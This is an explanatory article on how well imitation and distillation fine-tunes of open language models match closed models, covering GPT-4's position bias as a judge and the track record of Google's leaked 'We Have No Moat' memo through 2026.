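A second restriction came from OpenAI's terms, which prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for banning commercial use of Alpaca. LMSYS trained on conversations that users had already posted, so it didn't need to query OpenAI's models itself, but it still made its demo subject to OpenAI's terms and had no plans to release the conversations.

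### Whether GPT-4 was a fair judge

Vicuna's test relied entirely on GPT-4's scores, and researchers soon found that these depended on which answer GPT-4 read first. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge the answers to the same 80 questions in both orders. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions.

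With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat Alpaca-13B on 92.5% of the questions whichever answer came first, and swapping the order changed only four verdicts. GPT-4 was therefore reliable for ranking Vicuna above Alpaca, but poor for measuring the much smaller gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

Three of the researchers also judged the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers. GPT-4's verdict of win, tie or loss matched their majority verdict only 52.7% of the time. Agreement rose to 62.5% when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation before scoring, sampled several verdicts, and averaged over both orders of the two answers. The individual researchers matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, though each one's own vote counted toward that majority.

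The Vicuna team's own follow-up, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), was more favourable. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, and they agreed with one another 81%. These figures exclude ties and any verdict that changed with the order of the answers. With those included, the rates fall to 66% and 63%.

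Zheng and colleagues also tested whether padding an answer would raise its score. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, but GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

Some newer judges still favour the first answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, picked the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The newer GPT-4.1-mini picked it on 17, which could be chance.

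LMSYS moved to a harder test, MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 scores each answer separately. LMSYS also collected votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The table shows results from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). GPT-3.5-turbo is the model behind ChatGPT.

| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Arena rating | MMLU exam questions (%) |
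|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 1227 | 86.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 7.94 | 1130 | 70.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 1061 | 52.1 |
| Koala-13B | 5.35 | 992 | 44.7 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 930 | 48.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 2.61 | 826 | 47.0 |

On this test Vicuna earned 80% of GPT-3.5's score. The 69-point gap in their Arena ratings implies that visitors would choose Vicuna's answer about 40% of the time, leaving ties aside. That was a remarkable result for a $300 fine-tune, but Vicuna still trailed GPT-3.5, most of all in coding, mathematics and extracting information from a text. The exam scores show a different pattern from the other two columns, as Koala was far more pleasant to talk to than base LLaMA but scored slightly lower on MMLU.

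### Style and facts

All seven of Koala's creators, with one other researcher, wrote the best-known critique of imitation training, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained imitation models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better.

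The researchers next tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. They compared training on the general ChatGPT conversations (broad imitation) with training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test (targeted imitation).

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base LLaMA) | 17 | 20 |
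| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted imitation | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | 31 |

Targeted imitation improved both models and closed most of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT, while broad imitation made both worse at the test. Part of the drop may come from how the models phrase their answers, since the test accepts only exact matches and so penalises a model that has learned to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training conflicts with such benchmarks. Still, these scores give no evidence that the models had picked up ChatGPT's general knowledge.

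The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. GPT-4 classified the tone as authoritative in 57% of base LLaMA's answers and 98% of that imitation model's. One imitation model, asked to compare two machine-learning methods, wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but got the content completely wrong.

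Crowdworkers without expertise in a subject can easily miss such errors. The researchers had removed coding questions from the comparison because crowdworkers could not check them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' ratings, but this agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 judges quality well when a confident tone misleads both. The copied style had some value, because the models also learned to refuse some requests and produced less toxic text.

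Gudibande and colleagues found that adding imitation data barely helped, while a larger base model helped a lot. They concluded that open developers should work on better base models. They also listed several reasons for caution:

- ChatGPT's training data might have included some of the test questions, which would inflate its scores.
- They had collected imitation data only in simple ways.
- They had only trained the models to reproduce ChatGPT's answers, and had not tried using it to guide reinforcement learning.

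Other results suggest that the imitation study understated what fine-tuning could do. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on 370 million tokens, more than twice the largest amount in that study, and it scored 47.1% on MMLU, compared with 35.2% for LLaMA. A version trained on only 3,000 selected conversations scored 37.3% on MMLU but nearly matched the full version on MT-Bench (5.95 against 6.00). A few thousand conversations were thus enough to teach the style that GPT-4, the MT-Bench judge, rated highly, but a large gain on MMLU took far more data.

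### Guanaco's near-perfect score

Dettmers and colleagues built the Guanaco chatbots with QLoRA. On the Vicuna test, Guanaco-65B scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total, averaged over both orders of the answers, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. It was trained on about 9,000 examples from OASST1, a crowdsourced set of conversations whose rules forbade contributors from using GPT models, so it was not an imitation model. A small set of human-written examples could therefore teach a chatbot's manner at least as well as ChatGPT's output could.

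They nevertheless concluded that chatbot benchmarks were "not trustworthy" for measuring chatbot quality, and their own results support this. The 7B Guanaco scored 87.0% on the Vicuna test but 36.6% on MMLU. A 65B LLaMA they fine-tuned on FLAN v2, a collection of academic tasks, scored 63.9% on MMLU but 48.4% on the Vicuna test. Human raters ranked the 7B Guanaco third of eight systems, while GPT-4 ranked it last. On a larger set of 953 prompts, GPT-4 put ChatGPT slightly ahead of Guanaco-65B. Guanaco-65B scored 6.41 when LMSYS ran it on MT-Bench, which was 81% of GPT-3.5's score and nearly identical to Vicuna-13B's.

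### Imitating reasoning

The strongest evidence that imitation can transfer real ability came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had used reinforcement learning to train a large model, R1, to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek then generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, a method usually called distillation. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on these smaller models.

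| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 49.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 |

An AIME answer is a number that is either right or wrong, so a confident tone does not raise the score. The 8B Llama, not much larger than the original Alpaca, solved over five times as many of these problems as GPT-4o. GPT-4o was a weak baseline because it did not reason at length, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 79.2%. The smallest model beat GPT-4o at mathematics but was well behind it on science questions, which require more knowledge. Distillation also worked better than the main alternative, large-scale reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek applied that directly to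 a 32B Qwen model, it scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version.

DeepSeek had better base models than LLaMA, over ten times as many examples as Vicuna, and a different kind of example. Of these differences, the number of examples seems to matter least. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) cites s1-32B, a model that learned from 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

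The base model matters more than the imitation data, as Gudibande and colleagues had argued. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports training models on 6,000 solutions by QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model. This training brought a 32B Qwen model roughly to QwQ's level in mathematics, but it made Llama models worse on every test except GSM8K's school problems. Solutions from R1 suited a wider range of models, so the teacher's data also has to suit the student.

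The kind of data probably explains most of the contrast with 2023. Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on finished answers, and copying the form of an answer about Tanzania does not teach a model the name of the country's capital. A reasoning trace shows a procedure, such as trying an approach, checking it and starting again, which a model can apply to new problems using knowledge it already has. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that a 4B Qwen model improved by 23.3 percentage points on its training problems after training on correct reasoning traces, and by 21.5 points after training on incorrect ones. If the model had mainly been memorising content, the incorrect traces should have made it worse.

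*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) separates a model's accuracy, how often it solves a problem in one attempt, from its capability, which problems it can solve at all given many attempts. A 1.5B model that learned only reasoning patterns became more accurate but no more capable. Capability rose only when the teacher's data also added new knowledge, as DeepSeek's 800,000 samples probably did. DeepSeek wrote that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

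## Google's leaked "We Have No Moat" memo and how its predictions fared

In April 2023 a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, wrote an internal memo arguing that the people building on LLaMA would outdo both Google and OpenAI. It leaked a month later under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat is a business advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) traced the idea to the investor and gave size, patents, high entry costs and brand recognition as examples.

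### The document and its dates

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published the memo on 4 May 2023. Patel and Ahmad said that an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server and that they had verified its authenticity. They called it one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it. Love, Metz and Alba (2023) named Sernau as the author in *‘We have no secret sauce’*. They reported that he had posted the memo on an internal Google system in early April and that colleagues had since shared it thousands of times.

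In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge that he thought the memo was real. He had not read it in detail but disagreed with its conclusions, and he expected Google's researchers to keep producing the most important breakthroughs.

Two dates in the memo's closing timeline are wrong. It puts llama.cpp on 18 March 2023 and Vicuna on 19 March, but Gerganov created the llama.cpp repository on 10 March and LMSYS announced Vicuna on 30 March, the date in the memo's own link to the announcement. The Vicuna error matters because Sernau used these dates to show how fast open models were improving. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) describes a chart in which LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna score 68%, 76% and 92% of ChatGPT's total. Sernau added a label to the chart that put Vicuna one week after Alpaca, but the real interval was 17 days.

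The final entry, on the chatbot Open Assistant, is dated 15 April, but the memo was reportedly posted in early April. Sernau may have updated the text after posting it, or the reported date may be slightly off.

### The argument

Sernau made six main claims:

1. Anyone can fine-tune a model with LoRA for about $100. These improvements add up, so developers can keep a model current without paying for a full training run.
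2. People can improve small models so quickly that small models will overtake giant ones.
3. Customers will not pay for a restricted model when a free one is about as good.
4. Meta gains the most, because outsiders are improving its architecture for nothing.
5. Google cannot control how people use language models, because anyone it turns away can use an open one.
6. Google should therefore publish the weights of its own small models and work with open developers instead of competing with them.

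### How close open models have come

Sernau's premise was that Google's models had only "a slight edge" in quality. His evidence was mostly the early tests of Vicuna and Koala, which exaggerated how close those chatbots were to ChatGPT. The Next Platform, a trade publication, was largely sympathetic to the memo but considered its comparison of small models with large ones debatable. Later that month, Gudibande and colleagues raised a stronger objection: chatbots like Vicuna and Koala had copied ChatGPT's style without most of its knowledge.

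Sernau also overlooked the strongest competitor, GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. He mentioned it only as the judge of Vicuna's answers. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, while Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, scores 113. That 13-point gap is larger than the gap of about 8 points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

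Open models have since come much closer. Epoch AI measures their lag by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the current best open one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looks for the first closed model to reach the open model's score.

| Test | Period | Lag of the best open-weight model |
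|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch's furniture-assembly test (visual reasoning) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The last row compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with Anthropic's closed models. Kimi scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The newer Fable 5.2 led with 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

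These figures probably understate the gap. Epoch's average for 2026 rises from four months to six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one. Developers can also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. And closed developers do not always release their best models.

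SemiAnalysis returned to the question in August 2026 with *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), which divided the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, then others work out how it did so and copy the method. The paper found that open models matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time they had taken in the previous era. This is compatible with Epoch's slightly longer lag in 2026, because the closed developers have also kept improving their models after each breakthrough.

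Sernau wrote that open models "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance. By one measure, this happened for a time. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when Moonshot unveiled the model in October 2026, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index. But closed models still lead overall, and Sernau was wrong to tell Google that it "should not expect to be able to catch up".

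He also misjudged who the competition would be. He described a movement in which anyone could experiment with "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop", but the strongest open models now come from companies, most of them Chinese. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b briefly gave the United States the lead among open models in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking regained it for China that November (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In December 2026 the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the best closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi.

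### Cheap adapters and small models

Sernau was right that many small updates can add up to a large one. Sixteen rank-8 LoRA adapters added together can change a weight matrix in up to 128 independent directions instead of 8. This doesn't guarantee a better model, since a new adapter can undo an earlier one's gains. The imitation study had also suggested that the base model was the larger source of improvement.

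Developers do now improve existing models in stages. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. K3 was 95 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. But Moonshot was working on its own model, which has about 3 trillion weights, and such work can take a lot of compute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Moonshot's K2 models rose from 141 to 148 on Epoch's index, while Epoch's estimate of their total training compute rose from 3.0 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The later figure is more than ten times the compute used to train LLaMA-65B. Cheap adapters are useful for fitting a model to a task, but they have not replaced large training runs at the frontier.

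The prediction about small models did worse. Sernau advised Google to concentrate on models with fewer than 20 billion weights. The table shows some of the November 2026 scores from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ("Comparison of open-weight models"). Most of these models use only some of their weights for each token, which makes them faster, but the computer still has to store all the weights.

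| Open-weight model | Developer | Total weights | Weights used per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 16 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 billion | 17 billion | 31 |
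| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |

The eight highest-scoring open models on the full list all have more than 550 billion weights. Even "Inkling 2 Small" is nine times the size of the largest LLaMA. But larger models don't always score higher. The 27B Qwen model outscored one with 501 billion weights, and DeepSeek's model outscored one twice its size.

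Small models have also improved quickly in absolute terms. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year (*Open-weight models*). At 4.5 bits per weight, Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 15 GB and fits on a 24 GB gaming card. A home user can therefore run a far better model than the ones Sernau was excited about, though not one of the best available.

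Sernau also thought that small, carefully chosen datasets gave open developers an advantage. The later work on reasoning showed that this holds for some fine-tuning, but pretraining datasets grew larger. Epoch found that training data per active weight in open models had grown about threefold a year since 2022. Recent models used about 20 times as much data per weight as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

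### Whether people still pay

The memo came out when selling access to language models looked like a doubtful business. The newsletter Latent Space noted when discussing the memo that OpenAI had lost $540 million the year before. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told investors that a decade of spending on AI had left the company well placed. A more general objection to Sernau's reasoning was that brand and size can be moats, as Daniel's list shows, so a company may keep its customers after rivals have matched its technology.

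Customers have since paid a great deal for closed models. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue exceeded $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also described a fear that capable open models, at a fraction of the cost, would turn language models into a commodity and ruin closed developers' profit margins, though they were less pessimistic themselves. High revenue so far does not prove that selling closed models is a secure business.

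It also does not fully refute Sernau's prediction that people would stop paying once free models were "comparable in quality", because for most of the period free models were worse. Cloutier and colleagues argued that DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, did hardly any economically valuable work, and that only GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from the summer of 2026, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. In July, K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index, against 61 for the leader, Claude Opus 5 (Artificial Analysis, *Opus 5*, 2026). Closed models have therefore faced serious open competition for only a few months, and their customers may still switch.

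The free alternative has also changed since 2023, when it meant a file that someone could run on a laptop. Even at 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so most of its users will pay a company to run it. Moonshot itself had too few computers to meet demand for K3 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling it, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model for customers Moonshot cannot serve.

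In a survey of developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and 50% used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. High computing costs were the most common complaint, at 27%, while 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, favours open AI, but these particular results are unfavourable to open models.

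Sernau's prediction that prices would come under pressure has held up better. Mozilla estimates that the cheapest model of GPT-4's quality cost about one-sixtieth as much in 2026 as the cheapest had 45 months earlier. Competition from open models probably contributed, though better hardware and more efficient models would have cut prices anyway. DeepSeek more than doubled its list price for output in August 2026, so prices may not keep falling.

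### Meta's advantage

Sernau called Meta "the one clear winner" because the leaked model had brought it "an entire planet's worth of free labor". But in his timeline entry for 28 March 2023, when the chip company Cerebras released open models trained from scratch, he commented that the community no longer depended on LLaMA. If developers could change base models that easily, Meta did not own the ecosystem.

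For a while Meta strengthened its position. It opened Llama 2 to commercial use, and in July 2024 its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier. But Meta's rivals could also use the tools that outsiders had built for LLaMA. llama.cpp now runs models from many developers, and in 2026 Gerganov himself chose a Qwen model from Alibaba for daily work.

Meta now keeps its best models on its own servers. Epoch lists Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Meta followed it with Muse Wonder in October, but Artificial Analysis's November comparison of leading open-weight models includes no Meta models.

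Usage has also moved to other developers. OpenRouter routes users' requests to many models, and in August 2026, eight of the ten that handled the most text had open weights, according to Mozilla. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic, and they measure use, not how many new models developers fine-tune from each base. Llama may keep a larger share of those derivatives than of current use. For example, some of DeepSeek's distilled models are based on Llama.

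### Control over use, and what Google and OpenAI released

Sernau wrote that Google's and OpenAI's control over how people use their models was "a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose could use an open model instead. Hassabis worried about this in his July interview, pointing out that people without the skill to build a powerful system could still modify a released one. He expected the problem to grow as the systems became more capable.

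A closed developer's control depends on how far its model is ahead of open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Restricting a leading model can therefore keep a new hacking ability from becoming widely available for several months, which gives defenders some time to fix their software. After that an open model can usually do the same, and users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Sernau was right that restrictions could not last, but he treated a delay of months as worthless.

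Google and OpenAI later did roughly what Sernau had recommended. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, such as Gemma 2 9B in 2024 and Gemma 4 31B in April 2026, but keeps its larger Gemini models closed. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. The larger open model is useful, but GPT-5, which OpenAI kept closed to sell, is clearly better, scoring 150 on Epoch's index compared with 141 for gpt-oss-120b.

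Sernau hoped that publishing small models would let Google lead open development, as it had with Chrome and Android. That has not happened so far, and neither Google nor OpenAI has a model on Artificial Analysis's November list.
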